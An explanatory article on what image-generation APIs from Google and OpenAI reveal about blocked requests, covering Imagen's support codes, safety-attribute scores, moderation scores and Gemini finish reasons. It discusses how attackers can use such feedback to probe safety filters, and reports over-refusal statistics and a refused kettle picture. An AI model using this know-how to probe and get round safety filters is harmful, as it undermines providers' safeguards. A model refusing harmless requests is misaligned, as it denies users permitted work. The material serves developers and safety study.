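# Block reasons and safety scores in image-generation APIs, and their use in probing safety filters

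## What an image API can say about a blocked request

An image API (application programming interface) lets a developer's software send a written prompt, and sometimes a picture to edit, to an image generator and receive images in return. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and several smaller companies sell access to image APIs, and developers build them into design tools, online shops, games and chatbots. The people who type the prompts are often the developer's customers, so the company that runs the generator may never deal with them directly.

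Providers forbid some kinds of image, such as sexual pictures or realistic fakes of celebrities, and run filters to enforce the rules. A filter is a classifier or a larger AI model that checks a prompt or an image and either allows or blocks it. A block prevents the image from being generated or withholds the finished image. The provider can then return nothing, a bare error, a reason code (a label or number that stands for a category of content), a score, or a few sentences of explanation. Developers whose harmless requests have failed would like as much of this information as possible, as would people looking for requests that the filter misses.

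### From prompt to response

Suppose a visitor to a museum shop's website asks for a custom postcard of a medieval sword on a velvet cushion, and the shop's software sends the request to an image API. Before generation starts, a prompt filter checks the text and any uploaded picture. In a common design, a classifier scores the request in each of several categories, say 0.74 for violence, and the filter blocks the request if any score is above a threshold chosen by the provider. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* describe this kind of blocking for some categories. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden content, but also more harmless content.

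In many services, a language model receives the user's request before the image generator does, and may refuse it in words or rewrite it. Rewriting is often routine. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, the language model revises prompts to get better pictures, and the developer can read the revised prompt in a field of the response. Rewriting can also be a safety measure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers a "thinking" mode that OpenAI trained to turn risky requests into safe ones. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, 6.7% of the images from this mode broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

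Next the generator makes the image, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it, because the prompt doesn't fully determine what the image will show. In the same test of the standard mode, an automated grader judged 685 images to be violations. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529. The prompt check alone caught 60, the image check alone caught 129 (calculated by subtraction), and both missed 27. The test deliberately put the filters under pressure, so these results don't show how often ordinary customers run into a filter.

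The order of the steps varies by service. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against policy before it reaches OpenAI's image system. There, a second model examines all the inputs again and later checks the finished picture. Services also differ in what they do when a filter fires. Stability AI blurs the image or prevents its generation. Leonardo rejects flagged prompts but, according to its *Guide to Handling Not Safe for Work Image Generation (NSFW)*, delivers finished images with a flag and lets the developer decide whether to show them.

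The request for the sword postcard can fail at the prompt filter, the language model or the output filter, or because a server is overloaded or the shop has used up its quota. Whatever the cause, the visitor sees only that there is no postcard.

### Six amounts of detail

The table lists invented responses to the sword request, from least to most informative.

| Kind of feedback | Invented response | What the shop can infer |
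|---|---|---|
| Missing image | The shop asks for four images and receives three | One image went astray, for whatever reason |
| Generic error | "Request failed" | No image is coming; the cause may be a filter or a fault |
| Moderation stage | "Blocked at output" | The prompt passed and the finished picture did not |
| Category | "Blocked: violence" | The filter took the sword for violent content |
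| Numeric score | "Violence 0.74, threshold 0.70" | The request failed by a small margin |
| Explanation in words | "I can't draw a sword because swords can injure people" | The model misjudged a museum piece, if the explanation is true |

Services often report both the stage and the category of a block, and one provider may send a code for some blocks and nothing for others. Google's Imagen, for example, leaves blocked images out of the response without explanation unless the developer has asked for reasons.

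Generic errors can make it unclear whether a filter blocked a request. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) ran 5,940 test cases on each of four image-editing systems. Repeating the failed requests resolved every technical error for the Google and OpenAI systems, but Alibaba's service kept answering some requests with "Error code: 404". The researchers could not establish why, and they counted refusals and errors together as blocks. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), a study of copyright and trademark filters, had a similar problem with Google's Nano Banana model, which gave only an "unknown" error and had no code for filtered content. Manual tests showed that the error appeared where other models had refused on content grounds, so the study used it as a proxy for a block. That was a sensible guess, but it was unconfirmed, and a small shop would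 have far less data to base one on.

Naming the moderation stage, the point at which the block occurred, removes some of the doubt about a block. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* explains two statuses, one for a flagged input and one for a flagged result. AWS's *Stable Image Ultra request and response* describes a more detailed field, the finish reason, which records why generation ended. It distinguishes blocks on the prompt, the input image and the output image, and has a separate value for a technical error. A category adds the subject of the block, but not which feature of the request triggered the filter or how far the request was from the threshold.

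OpenAI's *Moderation* is a guide to a separate tool that classifies text and images. The tool gives an image a score between 0 and 1 in each category, which is the classifier's confidence that the image belongs there. A picture of mild violence can score close to 1 for violence, so the score should not be read as a measure of severity. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, which the tool flags, and about 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that rules built on particular scores may need recalibration.

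A language model can write a plausible reason for a refusal without access to the real cause, so a developer should probably trust a block code from the filter over the model's explanation. The explanation is still sometimes useful for showing that a block was absurd. In March 2025, Caio_P reported on Google's developer forum, in *Every image generation prompt to 2.0-flash-exp-image-generation*, that an experimental Gemini model had refused a request for a picture of a kettle on the ground that someone could fill it with boiling water and scald a person. According to the thread's title, however, every prompt failed, and the first reply suggested that the developer had called a function that does not generate images. If so, the failure had little to do with the danger of kettles.

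### What a developer does with a reason

A false block is one that stops a request the provider's own policy allows. It is hard to say how common false blocks are in everyday use, but they are easy to provoke. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembled harmless prompts that looked risky and tested them on four image models. On prompts about the privacy of individuals, Imagen 3 refused 36.0%. DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% through its API and 88.0% through ChatGPT, so the layers around a model can affect refusals more than the model itself. One harmless prompt, for a tutorial picture about fireworks in the video game Minecraft, failed on two of the four models.

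Stricter filtering tends to go with better safety. Across models and categories, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between refusing harmless prompts and handling harmful ones safely. A provider with a good filter should therefore expect to regularly frustrate customers who did nothing wrong, and those customers need some way to tell a mistaken block from an intended one. Rewording a prompt without knowing why it was blocked is a poor substitute. When the researchers had prompts rewritten to avoid false blocks, the new versions often lost the original meaning.

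Knowing both the stage and the category of a block can quickly show why a request was refused. While preparing *VisualErase* (2026), a method for removing chosen concepts from image generators, researchers asked an OpenAI-based service to make the face in a photograph of Taylor Swift unrecognisable. The output filter blocked the first attempt. When they described the task as face de-identification, the service blocked the request at the input stage, under the category of public figures. This suggested that the service had a policy about famous people and that rephrasing the request was unlikely to help. The researchers did not upload any of their other test set, which contained nudity, or try to bypass the service's safeguards for it.

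Software can also use the reason to decide whether to try again. After a server failure, it should wait and repeat the request. After a block on the prompt, an identical request will most likely fail again. After a block on the output, the next picture of the sword may pass, because generators usually start from random numbers. OpenAI advises developers to retry temporary server failures automatically, but not requests that need a change to the prompt or input images. Developers can't follow that advice if they receive only "request failed".

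OpenAI recommends that most applications show users a generic message and keep the details for logs, support staff and light hints. In the museum shop, the visitor might read that the picture could not be made and that a different description may help, while the person who answers complaints sees "violence, output" and recognises that the request was blocked by mistake.

Finally, reasons help a developer notice an abusive customer. Forty blocks for sexual content from one account in an evening suggest abuse far more strongly than one blocked sword does. Without categories, the shop would see only forty failures, which could equally be a fault in its own software. The developer also has its own interests to protect, because the provider may hold the whole business responsible for what one customer does. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore suggest attaching a scrambled identifier for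 each end user to every request, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for everyone else. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company cuts off that identifier completely in high-confidence cases.

### Why attackers receive the same answers

Probing means sending many requests to learn what a filter blocks. Attackers do it to find forbidden content that the filter lets through, but it also has legitimate uses. Cheng and colleagues, for example, probed four models to measure false blocks.

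Ideally a provider would explain its blocks to the first group and not to the second, but it has no dependable way to tell them apart. An attacker can open the same kind of developer account as the museum shop, with the same kind of payment card and documentation. An attacker can also steal a key, the secret string that software uses to prove which account it belongs to, and then receive whatever the real owner would have received. Vetting customers before giving them detailed reasons would help against false accounts but not against stolen keys. Honest developers may also have customers who are probing the filter. Generic messages to end users make this harder, but an attacker who calls the API directly never sees those messages.

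It is also hard to identify an attacker by their behaviour over a few requests. The VisualErase researchers were blocked, changed their wording and were blocked again. An attacker's first two requests could look exactly like that. The pattern may become clearer over hundreds of requests, and some proposed defences rely on this.

How much an attacker gains from a blocked request depends on the form of the feedback. Score feedback includes a number that shows how close the content is to being blocked, while label-only feedback gives the decision without a number. Suppose the museum shop tries two descriptions of its sword, which score 0.84 and 0.74 against a blocking threshold of 0.70. With score feedback, the shop can see that the second description came closer to passing, whereas label-only feedback shows only that both were blocked. An attacker with a forbidden subject could use the scores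 in the same way, and experiments have measured how much that helps. Feedback that gives the stage or category of a block is still label-only, but it reveals more than a yes or no because it indicates which check blocked the request and on what grounds.

Even if a provider suppresses every code and message, someone probing the filter can still label each request by whether a picture arrives. This label is imperfect, because a picture can arrive without the filter having missed anything. When OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce violations through one of its Images 2.5 models and the surrounding safeguards, 77.0% ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in a violation that would have reached the user. Someone probing that system would have to look at each picture to find out whether the request had produced a violation.

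## Google Imagen's reason codes

Imagen is a family of image generators that Google sold through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI models. When Imagen blocked a prompt or a finished image, the developer could receive an eight-digit "support code" and look it up in a table that Google published. Most of the codes stand for one category of content, such as violence, in either the prompt or the image. By December 2026 every known shutdown date for Imagen had passed, but Google's video generator uses many of the same codes.

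### How Imagen reported a block

A request to Imagen consisted of a prompt and a list of parameters (settings). One parameter, includeRaiReason, determined whether the response gave reasons for blocks ("RAI" stands for "responsible AI"). The response also depended on when the block happened.

If a filter blocked the prompt or an uploaded picture, the whole request failed with a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request. In one example from Google's Imagen guide, the main message attributes the block to sensitive words and suggests rephrasing the prompt. The support code appears much further down, at the end of debugging text that repeats the message twice. If the museum shop's software logged only the main message, the shop would never see the code.

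If the prompt passed, Imagen made the pictures, up to four per request on most versions, and the output filter checked them. The request counted as a success even if the filter blocked some of the pictures. With includeRaiReason off, Imagen left the blocked pictures out of the response. With it on, the response included a field called raiFilteredReason, which reported the blocked pictures in one of two ways, depending on the model version. Google's examples use a request for four pictures, two of which the filter blocked.

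| Format | Blocked prompt | Two of four pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code per picture | Error 400 without a support code | Two entries, each with the code 56562880 (violence) |
| Count | Error 400 with a support code | One message stating that the filter removed two pictures |

In these examples, neither format supplies a code at both stages.

The count adds very little, since a shop that asked for four pictures and received two already knows that two are missing. The message does confirm that a filter, not a fault, was responsible and that Google will not charge for the blocked pictures. But it doesn't give the category or indicate whether both pictures failed for the same reason. One picture of the sword might have shown blood and the other a stranger's face, and the shop would need to fix those in different ways. The message also attributes the block to the developer's "current safety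 filter threshold", which could lead the developer to loosen it. That wouldn't help with a block over a face, which depends on a different setting.

Errors that developers posted on Google's forums only partly show which versions used which format. Google's imagegeneration@006, released in March 2024, returned codes for a blocked input, as in the count format. An Imagen 3 error had the same three closing sentences as the count message, about charges, rephrasing and feedback, but added a support code after them. Both versions therefore probably used the count format. If so, earlier versions may have returned a code per picture, but this is inferred only by elimination.

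Whether Imagen returned codes or messages may have depended on a setting as well as the version. Google Cloud's *VisionGenerativeModelParams*, a technical list of Imagen's parameters, includes showRaiErrorCodes, a switch for returning codes instead of messages. The Imagen guide does not list this switch among its safety parameters, so many developers probably never found it.

Software between Imagen and the developer could also lose detail. React Native Firebase adapts Firebase, Google's toolkit for building apps, to the popular React Native framework. Its page *Interface ImagenGenerationResponse&lt;T&gt;* documents a response with room for only one reason, however many pictures the filter blocked. Apple developers using Firebase received a special error if the filter blocked every picture, so filtering could produce either a short list of pictures or an error.

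### What happened if nobody asked

Google's documentation is inconsistent about what Imagen did when a request omitted includeRaiReason. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists the default as true, so the developer should have received reasons. According to Google's Imagen guide, omitting the parameter has the same effect as setting it to false, and blocked images are left out of the response without a reason.

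*Generate images*, an older, unofficial copy of Google's reference for the Imagen API, gives the default as false. The newest model it lists is a version of Imagen 3 from January 2025, so it probably predates the release of Imagen 4 that August. By February 2026, Google Cloud was giving the default as true. The most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that Google changed the default in between and did not update the guide. The default could also have differed between versions, or the settings page could be wrong. Imagen is past its shutdown dates, so it is too late to check with a test request.

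A developer could avoid the problem by setting the parameter explicitly. A default of false would have withheld the codes from developers who didn't know about the parameter, but it would hardly have hindered anyone who wanted the codes for probing, since an attacker could also set the parameter.

### Reading the code table

In August 2026, Google's table listed 25 codes in 14 categories. Eleven codes applied to the prompt, eleven applied to the image, and three were ambiguous.

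| Category | Prompt code | Image code |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 61493863 | 56562880 |
| Celebrity | 29310472 | 15236754 |
| Sexual | 90789179 | 63429089, 43188360 |
| Dangerous content | 62263041 | None |
| People/Face | None | 39322892 |
| Other | 42876398 | 29578790, 74803281 |

The museum shop would know to reword its prompt if it received code 61493863, but could try the same prompt again if it received 56562880. Someone probing the filter would learn the same things, but the codes are label-only feedback, so they don't show how close a request came to passing.

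The sexual category has two image codes, and Google doesn't explain the difference. They might belong to two classifiers or to two degrees of explicitness. Dangerous content, toxic content, vulgar content and personal information have no image code. This makes sense for vulgarity, which is mostly a matter of words, but it is harder to explain for dangerous content, since pictures can be dangerous too. Perhaps the image filter reports such pictures under another category.

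The "Other" category covers "miscellaneous safety issues". A developer who receives one of its three codes learns whether the prompt or the image caused the block, but not what subject triggered it. This may not be rare, since the sample error for a blocked prompt in Google's guide carries the "Other" code. "Prohibited content" is hardly clearer, because Google defines it as the detection of prohibited content. In its guide to Veo, the video generator, Google Cloud describes the same category as content "related to child safety or other sensitive content". That range is wide, and a developer would want to know whether a customer's request involved child safety or something less serious.

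Two of the three ambiguous codes are for third-party content, which presumably means copyrights and trademarks. The table lists two stages for them but doesn't show which code applies to which stage. The third code is for a combined category called "Celebrity or child". It is used at both stages and for both subjects, so a developer who receives it can't tell whether it refers to a celebrity or a child.

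### Codes that depend on settings

Some codes reflect the developer's settings as much as the content. The personGeneration parameter determined whether Imagen could draw nobody, adults only, or people of all ages. A picture of a family at a museum could return a "Child" code under "adults only" but pass under "all ages". According to Google Cloud, the Imagen 4 generation models allowed all ages by default, while those of Imagen 3 allowed only adults. A developer who relied on the default and upgraded might therefore have stopped getting "Child" codes for the same prompts.

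To fix such a block, the developer needs to change the setting rather than reword the prompt, or in some cases ask Google for permission. For some projects, Google limited the generation of people, and of children in particular, to an allowlist of approved customers.

The safetySetting parameter set the filters' thresholds. Developers could choose among three levels, with the middle one as the default. A fourth level was looser still, but Firebase warned that customers might need Google's approval to use it. The codes were the same at every level, so a violence code from the strictest level could refer to much milder content than one from the loosest. It is unclear whether the parameter also applied to prompts, because Google Cloud's settings page describes it in one place as governing generated images and in another as affecting prompts too. If the first description is right, loosening the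 setting would not have helped a developer whose prompt was blocked.

### A portrait of John Smith

mkcoder, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, asked for a close-up of a determined man in a sharp suit with short brown hair. The prompt called him John Smith. mkcoder requested one picture, turned reasons on, and chose the loosest filter level available without special approval. Imagen answered that it had filtered out all the images, and gave the code 29310472.

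In Google's table, that is the celebrity code for prompts. The filter probably reacted to the name, an English name so common that some well-known people have had it. The code also makes other explanations unlikely. The forum reply recommended removing the name, but it also listed "determined" and "sharp suit" as possible triggers and suggested loosening the safety level further. It did not mention the code. Anyone who looked up the code could have started with the name and skipped most of this advice.

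The code doesn't prove that the name caused the block, since Google's description of the category would also cover a prompt that described a famous person without naming one. Google Cloud's *Package cloud.ai.large_models.vision*, a reference for programmers, includes a field for "blocked entities", meaning blocklist entries that the system has detected. That field could supply the missing detail, but the error that mkcoder posted contained no such information. mkcoder also did not report sending the same prompt without the name, which would have been an obvious test.

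The message and the code also point to different filtering stages. According to the message, Imagen had filtered out generated images, but the code applies to the prompt, so mkcoder couldn't tell whether the same prompt was worth sending again. Google may use the same message for any request that returns no images, or it may have changed the table since the post. The code is probably more reliable because it is more specific.

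mkcoder probably could not have got John Smith through by changing the personGeneration setting. Google's rule on celebrities seems to have changed. Under the older rule, recorded in *Generate images*, no setting allowed celebrities. Google Cloud's newer settings page describes the adults-only option as "including celebrities". The older rule seems more likely to have applied to mkcoder's post, which was about Imagen 3. mkcoder also spelled the parameter as person_generation, which the API may have ignored, but that should have made no difference because the value mkcoder wanted was the default.

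Other developers in the thread had a different problem with images of people. One wrote that Imagen 3 drew a dog walking in a sunny park but rejected a request for an adult man walking the dog. According to the error message, only customers on the allowlist could use the personGeneration setting. Another developer reported being on the allowlist and using the setting for weeks before every request began to fail. For both, the message was more useful than a "People/Face" code would have been, because it attributed the failure to the account rather than the image.

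Written explanations could also mislead. In *Imagen3 broken?*, eelclip described asking for an artistic picture of pasta with tomato sauce in a rustic setting and receiving an error about the allowlist for images of children. A respondent on the forum called the message misleading and guessed that something else in the prompt had triggered the filter, but still recommended requesting access to the feature for generating images of children.

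### Four codes for a playing card

In *Vertex edit_image failing with "Responsible AI practices" error message*, AlanKrueger uploaded a picture of a card from the fantasy game Magic: The Gathering and tried to place the card on various generated backgrounds with imagegeneration@006. He wanted to use the results to train software to recognise the card. The service returned a 400 error that identified the input image as the cause and listed four codes: 43188360, 72817394, 49114662 and 63429089.

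Two of these are image codes for sexual content and two are image codes for prohibited content. AlanKrueger suspected that the elf's skin in a drawing had triggered the filter, and the sexual codes support that. This is less clearly a false block than the John Smith case. AlanKrueger thought it was one, but the forum reply described the elf as partially nude and suggested choosing another card. The codes can't settle the disagreement, because they record what a classifier detected, not whether Google's policy forbids it.

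The two codes for prohibited content are more troubling. They could mean that the filter detected possible signs of something much worse than a bare shoulder, or that a drawing that one classifier scores as sexual tends to trigger related classifiers too. The response doesn't show whether the checks were independent, so the four codes may not be four separate findings.

All four codes are labeled "output" in Google's table, although according to the message, the uploaded card caused the block. The label probably refers to the kind of classifier, with "output" codes coming from checks on images, including uploaded ones, and "input" codes from checks on text. The Veo guide supports this reading, since in its sample error Google Cloud blocks an input image with code 15236754, which Imagen's table lists as an output code for celebrities.

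If so, a developer who edits pictures should use the error to identify the stage at which the block occurred, and the code only to identify the category. The table alone would have suggested to AlanKrueger that the card had passed and a generated background had been blocked, so another attempt might work. The error implied that the service would keep rejecting the card itself, but it didn't show which part of the drawing had caused the rejection or whether cropping would have helped.

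### Imagen's retirement

Google retired imagegeneration@006 and two older versions on September 24, 2025. Google Cloud set June 30, 2026 as the retirement date for Imagen 3 and Imagen 4. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave June 24 as the date for all Imagen models across Google. *Supported End of Gemini AI Image*, a Google forum post, gave August 17 for an Imagen 4 model on the Gemini API, a separate route to Google's models.

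The June dates did not apply to everyone. In *Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 publisher models return 404* (2026), a developer reported that an Imagen 4 request had succeeded in an older project on July 27. The same request failed in a new project with a 404 error, meaning that the model could not be found or the project had no access to it, and was still failing on August 3. Google Cloud ends new access to a model a month before retiring it, so the results fit a shutdown postponed to August better than a fault in the new project, although Google had not confirmed this in the thread. By December the August date was more than three months past, so developers should assume that Imagen is no longer available.

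A retired model typically returns a 404 error, whereas a blocked prompt returned a 400. If the museum shop's software treated every failure as a block, it would now tell visitors to reword their postcard prompts, which wouldn't help because the model has been retired.

Most of the code table remains in Google's documentation, although Imagen has been discontinued. In November 2026 Google Cloud still listed many of the same numbers for Veo, with the same broad categories. Google directs former Imagen customers to its Gemini image models, and Google Cloud's safety page for those models reprints nearly the whole table, without the codes for third-party content. However, the Gemini models also report blocks through finish reasons and refuse some requests with a text reply, so software that looks only for a support code can miss a refusal.

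## Google Imagen's safety-attribute scores

Besides support codes, Imagen could return safety-attribute scores, which measured a classifier's confidence that a prompt or picture belonged to a category such as Violence or Politics. Developers requested the scores with the includeSafetyAttributes parameter, which was off by default. Imagen returned scores only for prompts and pictures that its filters had allowed, so the scores could help a developer review what got through but did little to explain a block.

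### Google's sample response

With the parameter on, Imagen scored each prompt on 12 safety attributes and attached scores to each picture it returned. Google rounded every score to one decimal place, leaving 11 possible values from 0 to 1. Ordinary rounding turns anything below 0.05 into 0, so a reported 0 may have been a small positive score.

The sample response in Google's Imagen guide is for a request that produced one picture. It contains a list with two entries, followed by the model's identifier. The picture's entry holds the picture, encoded as text, and its file format, PNG. Two lists follow, one with the categories Porn and Violence and the other with the scores 0.1 and 0.2. Software matches the lists by position, so this picture scored 0.1 for Porn and 0.2 for Violence.

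The prompt's entry has no picture. Its contentType field is "Positive Prompt", and its two lists have 12 items each. The prompt is called "positive" because some versions of Imagen also accepted a negative prompt, which describes what to keep out of the picture. The guide mentions scores only for the positive prompt.

| Attribute | Prompt score | Picture score | Similar category in the code table |
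|---|---|---|---|
| Death, Harm & Tragedy | 0 | Not listed | None |
| Firearms & Weapons | 0 | Not listed | None |
| Hate | 0 | Not listed | Hate |
| Health | 0 | Not listed | None |
| Illicit Drugs | 0 | Not listed | None |
| Politics | 0 | Not listed | None |
| Porn | 0.2 | 0.1 | Sexual |
| Religion & Belief | 0 | Not listed | None |
| Toxic | 0.1 | Not listed | Toxic |
| Violence | 0 | 0.2 | Violence |
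| Vulgarity | 0.1 | Not listed | Vulgar |
| War & Conflict | 0 | Not listed | None |

The prompt scored 0 for Violence and the picture scored 0.2. Imagen may have drawn something slightly violent that the prompt didn't mention. But the two scores may not be comparable, because one comes from checking text and the other from checking a picture.

Imagen's scores, like OpenAI's, express confidence, not severity, so 0.2 does not mean "slightly violent". Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the Gemini models, treats confidence and severity as separate scores.

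Google doesn't explain why the picture has only two scores. The image classifier probably covered fewer categories than the prompt classifier. Imagen probably wasn't leaving out zeros, because the prompt's list includes nine of them. If the image classifier did cover fewer categories, the museum shop would have received a Firearms & Weapons score for its description of the sword but not for the picture.

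The prompt's scores are in the same list as the pictures, so a program that counted pictures by counting entries would report two when there was only one. The contentType field identifies the prompt's entry, but Google's documentation for its Java toolkit marks that field "Internal use only".

Google's *SafetyAttributes*, a technical description of this part of the response, includes labels for detected objects, which the sample lacks. Each label has a description, a confidence score and the pixel coordinates of a box around the object. Such a box could have shown AlanKrueger which part of his playing card had triggered the filter. It is unclear whether ordinary developers ever received these labels. If Imagen withheld them for blocked images, as it did the scores, AlanKrueger would not have seen them.

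### No scores for blocked content

Google's guide is inconsistent about whether blocked pictures get safety-attribute information. In one place it lists this information for "all generated images", and in another it excludes pictures that the filter blocked. Google Cloud's settings page supports the exclusion, since it limits the scores to "unfiltered input and output". A blocked prompt returned the 400 error described earlier, without scores. According to Google, turning on includeSafetyAttributes was enough to get the detailed form of that error, so on some versions a developer who requested scores for a blocked prompt would have received a support code.

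So Imagen could never have sent the museum shop the response "Violence 0.74, threshold 0.70". Developers most need an explanation when a request is blocked, but the shop couldn't have told whether its request was barely over the threshold or far above it.

Someone probing the filter also lacked scores for blocked content, but could still learn from the scores for allowed content. If two prompts passed with Violence scores of 0.3 and 0.6, the second was probably closer to being blocked, assuming the filter used the same classifier that produced the scores. Google hasn't said why it withheld scores for blocked content. It may have wanted to make probing harder, or it may have designed the scores for another purpose.

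The scores may have been meant to let developers apply stricter rules than Google's. A toy shop, for example, might reject any request whose prompt scored 0.5 or more for Firearms & Weapons, even if Imagen allowed it. The shop would need scores only for allowed content, because Imagen would already have blocked the rest.

Developers could sometimes combine scores with codes to decide how to respond to a block. Suppose the museum shop asked for four pictures and received two, along with two violence codes. If the prompt had scored 0 for Violence, the wording was probably not at fault, and the shop could reasonably try the same prompt again. If it had scored 0.6, rewording it would make more sense.

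Rounding made all of these comparisons less precise. Two allowed prompts with underlying scores of 0.56 and 0.64 would both have appeared as 0.6, while scores of 0.64 and 0.66 would have appeared as 0.6 and 0.7. A developer adjusting a prompt, or someone probing the filter, could therefore miss a real improvement or read too much into a trivial one. Google doesn't say that it rounded the scores to hinder probing.

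### Scores without filters and filters without scores

Google warns that safety attributes and safety filters do not correspond one to one. Going by their names, only five of the 12 attributes have a counterpart among the 14 categories in the code table. Nine of those categories, including Celebrity, Child and Personal information, have no similar attribute.

mkcoder's prompt for the John Smith portrait described a man in a sharp suit and was blocked with the celebrity code, but none of the 12 attributes covers celebrities. Even if Imagen had scored blocked prompts, every score could have been 0, so a developer who took low scores as a sign that a prompt was safe would have had no warning of this block. Someone probing the filter also can't use the scores for guidance in nine of the 14 categories, because those categories have no matching attribute.

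In other cases, Imagen scored an attribute but did not block content because of it. Google gives Health as an example, so a hospital's poster could have scored 0.9 for Health without getting any closer to a block. Google names no other examples, so a developer who saw a high score for Politics or Religion & Belief couldn't tell whether it affected blocking. Developers could waste time, and people probing the filter could waste requests, trying to lower a score that had no effect.

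Imagen may have inherited its approach to these attributes from Google's older text models. The documentation of an outside programmer's package, pub.dev's *VertexAIPredictionSafetyAttributes class*, describes the scores that came with PaLM, an earlier Google language model. They covered harmful categories and also topics that "may be considered sensitive", but Google blocked responses based on only four categories: Derogatory, Toxic, Sexual and Violent. A bank that wants to keep politics out of its advertisements, for example, might use the other scores to filter a subject that Google could have no reason to forbid.

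Google also hides the scores of some "internal sensitive safety filters" and doesn't say which filters these are. They may include the filters behind the "Prohibited content" codes, since no attribute resembles that category and Google Cloud's description of it for Veo includes child safety. Without the scores, developers can't tell when a harmless prompt is close to triggering one of these filters, and anyone probing them has only blocks and codes to work from. The most obvious reason to hide the scores is to stop people from using them to probe the filters, but this is an inference, as Google doesn't explain the decision.

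### How much information a response can hold

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer chosen from N equally likely possibilities carries log₂ N bits, which is the most that any feedback with N possible values can carry.

| Feedback | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed or blocked | 2 | 1 bit |
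| One rounded score | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One of 25 support codes | 25 | 4.6 bits |
| Twelve rounded scores | 11¹², or about 3.1 trillion | 41.5 bits |

The two picture scores in Google's sample raise the maximum information in that response to about 48.4 bits. Imagen could also return several codes at once, as it did for AlanKrueger's card. If every combination of the 25 codes were possible, the codes could carry up to 25 bits. However, a developer couldn't get both a code and 12 scores for a blocked prompt, because Imagen scored only the prompts it allowed.

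Real responses carry less information than these maximums because some answers are much more common than others. If a filter allows 95% of a developer's prompts, each yes or no carries about 0.29 bits on average, since the developer could usually have guessed the answer. The same applies to scores. Nine of the 12 prompt scores in Google's sample are 0. If each attribute scored 0 for three-quarters of all prompts and the other ten values were equally likely for the rest, each score would carry about 1.6 bits, and all 12 together at most 19.7 bits, less than half the theoretical maximum.

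Correlated scores reduce the total further. A battle scene would probably raise "Violence", "War & Conflict", "Firearms & Weapons" and "Death, Harm & Tragedy" together. If those four scores were always identical, three of them would add no information, and the maximum for 12 scores would fall from 41.5 bits to 31.1. Repeating an unchanged request with the same seed, the number from which the generator starts its random choices, should also add no information, because Google Cloud says the results are consistent and the scores should therefore be the same.

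Much of the remaining information is irrelevant to any one question. The Health and Vulgarity scores, for example, are almost useless to the museum shop for judging how close its sword is to a block for violence. The Violence score carries at most 3.5 bits, which is less than the maximum for a support code. The shop also can't use it to calculate the distance to the threshold, because Google gives its filter levels names instead of numbers.

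Experiments that count the requests a search needs with and without scores are therefore a better guide than counting bits to how much scores help someone probing a filter. A bit count can't show this because a single relevant score, which indicates which of two prompts is closer to a block, can help more than a dozen irrelevant ones.

### OpenAI's separate moderation endpoint

OpenAI provides scores through its moderation endpoint, the separate classification tool used in the war-film example. It returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of 13 categories, plus one overall flag. Developers can use it for free, within limits on the number of requests. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes its main purpose as helping developers protect their users and applications.

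The endpoint only classifies content and leaves blocking to the developer, so it returns scores even for content it flags, such as the war-film frame. OpenAI recommends that developers use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. The scores are also finer-grained than Imagen's. Google's rounding would have turned the frame's violence score of about 0.86 into 0.9.

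Only six of the 13 categories work for images: sexual content, violence, graphic violence and three kinds of self-harm. In the other seven, an image sent without text always scores 0. A developer who didn't know this could take a 0 for hate as evidence that a poster was harmless, even though the endpoint hadn't checked it for hate.

For text, OpenAI can return moderation scores for the user's input and the model's answer along with the answer, so developers no longer need a separate request to get them. The scores don't affect what the model writes, and they can flag even a refusal if it discusses harmful content.

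The museum shop could send its prompt to the endpoint before paying for a picture. Low scores would be mildly reassuring, but the image generator might still refuse the request. OpenAI's guide to the endpoint doesn't describe the image generator's filter, so the reasons to expect the two to disagree are partly inferred.

The clearest reason is that the two systems cover different subjects. None of the endpoint's 13 categories covers celebrities or copyright, so the photograph of Taylor Swift in VisualErase, which led to a block under the public-figures category, could plausibly score close to 0 in all of them. Conversely, the endpoint flags the war-film frame, but an image generator whose policy allows battle scenes might draw something very similar.

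The two systems may also check different material. The shop would have scored its original wording, not a language model's rewrite of it or the generated image.

Even with the same categories and material, two classifiers would sometimes disagree, because neither is perfect. OpenAI measured the endpoint's accuracy on text with the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a classifier finds violations without raising false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On datasets available in September 2024, the endpoint's results ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.875 for violence. OpenAI's document gives no equivalent results for images.

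Someone probing the image generator can therefore get free, detailed scores from the endpoint, but they may come from a different classifier than the one the generator's filter uses. How useful the scores are depends on how often the endpoint and the filter agree, and neither of OpenAI's documents on the endpoint gives that rate.

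## Google's Gemini image models: finish reasons and refusals in words

Gemini is Google's family of general-purpose AI models. Several versions, nicknamed Nano Banana, generate images, and Google recommends these to former Imagen customers. A Gemini image model can also write, so it can decline a request in its own words. Filters also check the prompt and the picture, so Google describes three ways an unsafe request can fail.

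| What happens | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| The model declines | Usually a text reply, with the finish reason STOP |
| A filter blocks the prompt | A block reason |
| A filter blocks the picture | A finish reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT |

### An answer without a picture

In Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the technical reference for Gemini's responses, STOP means that the model reached a natural stopping point or text that the developer had set as a stopping point. Successful requests also end with STOP, so the museum shop's software can't use it to tell whether it received a postcard or only a paragraph about swords.

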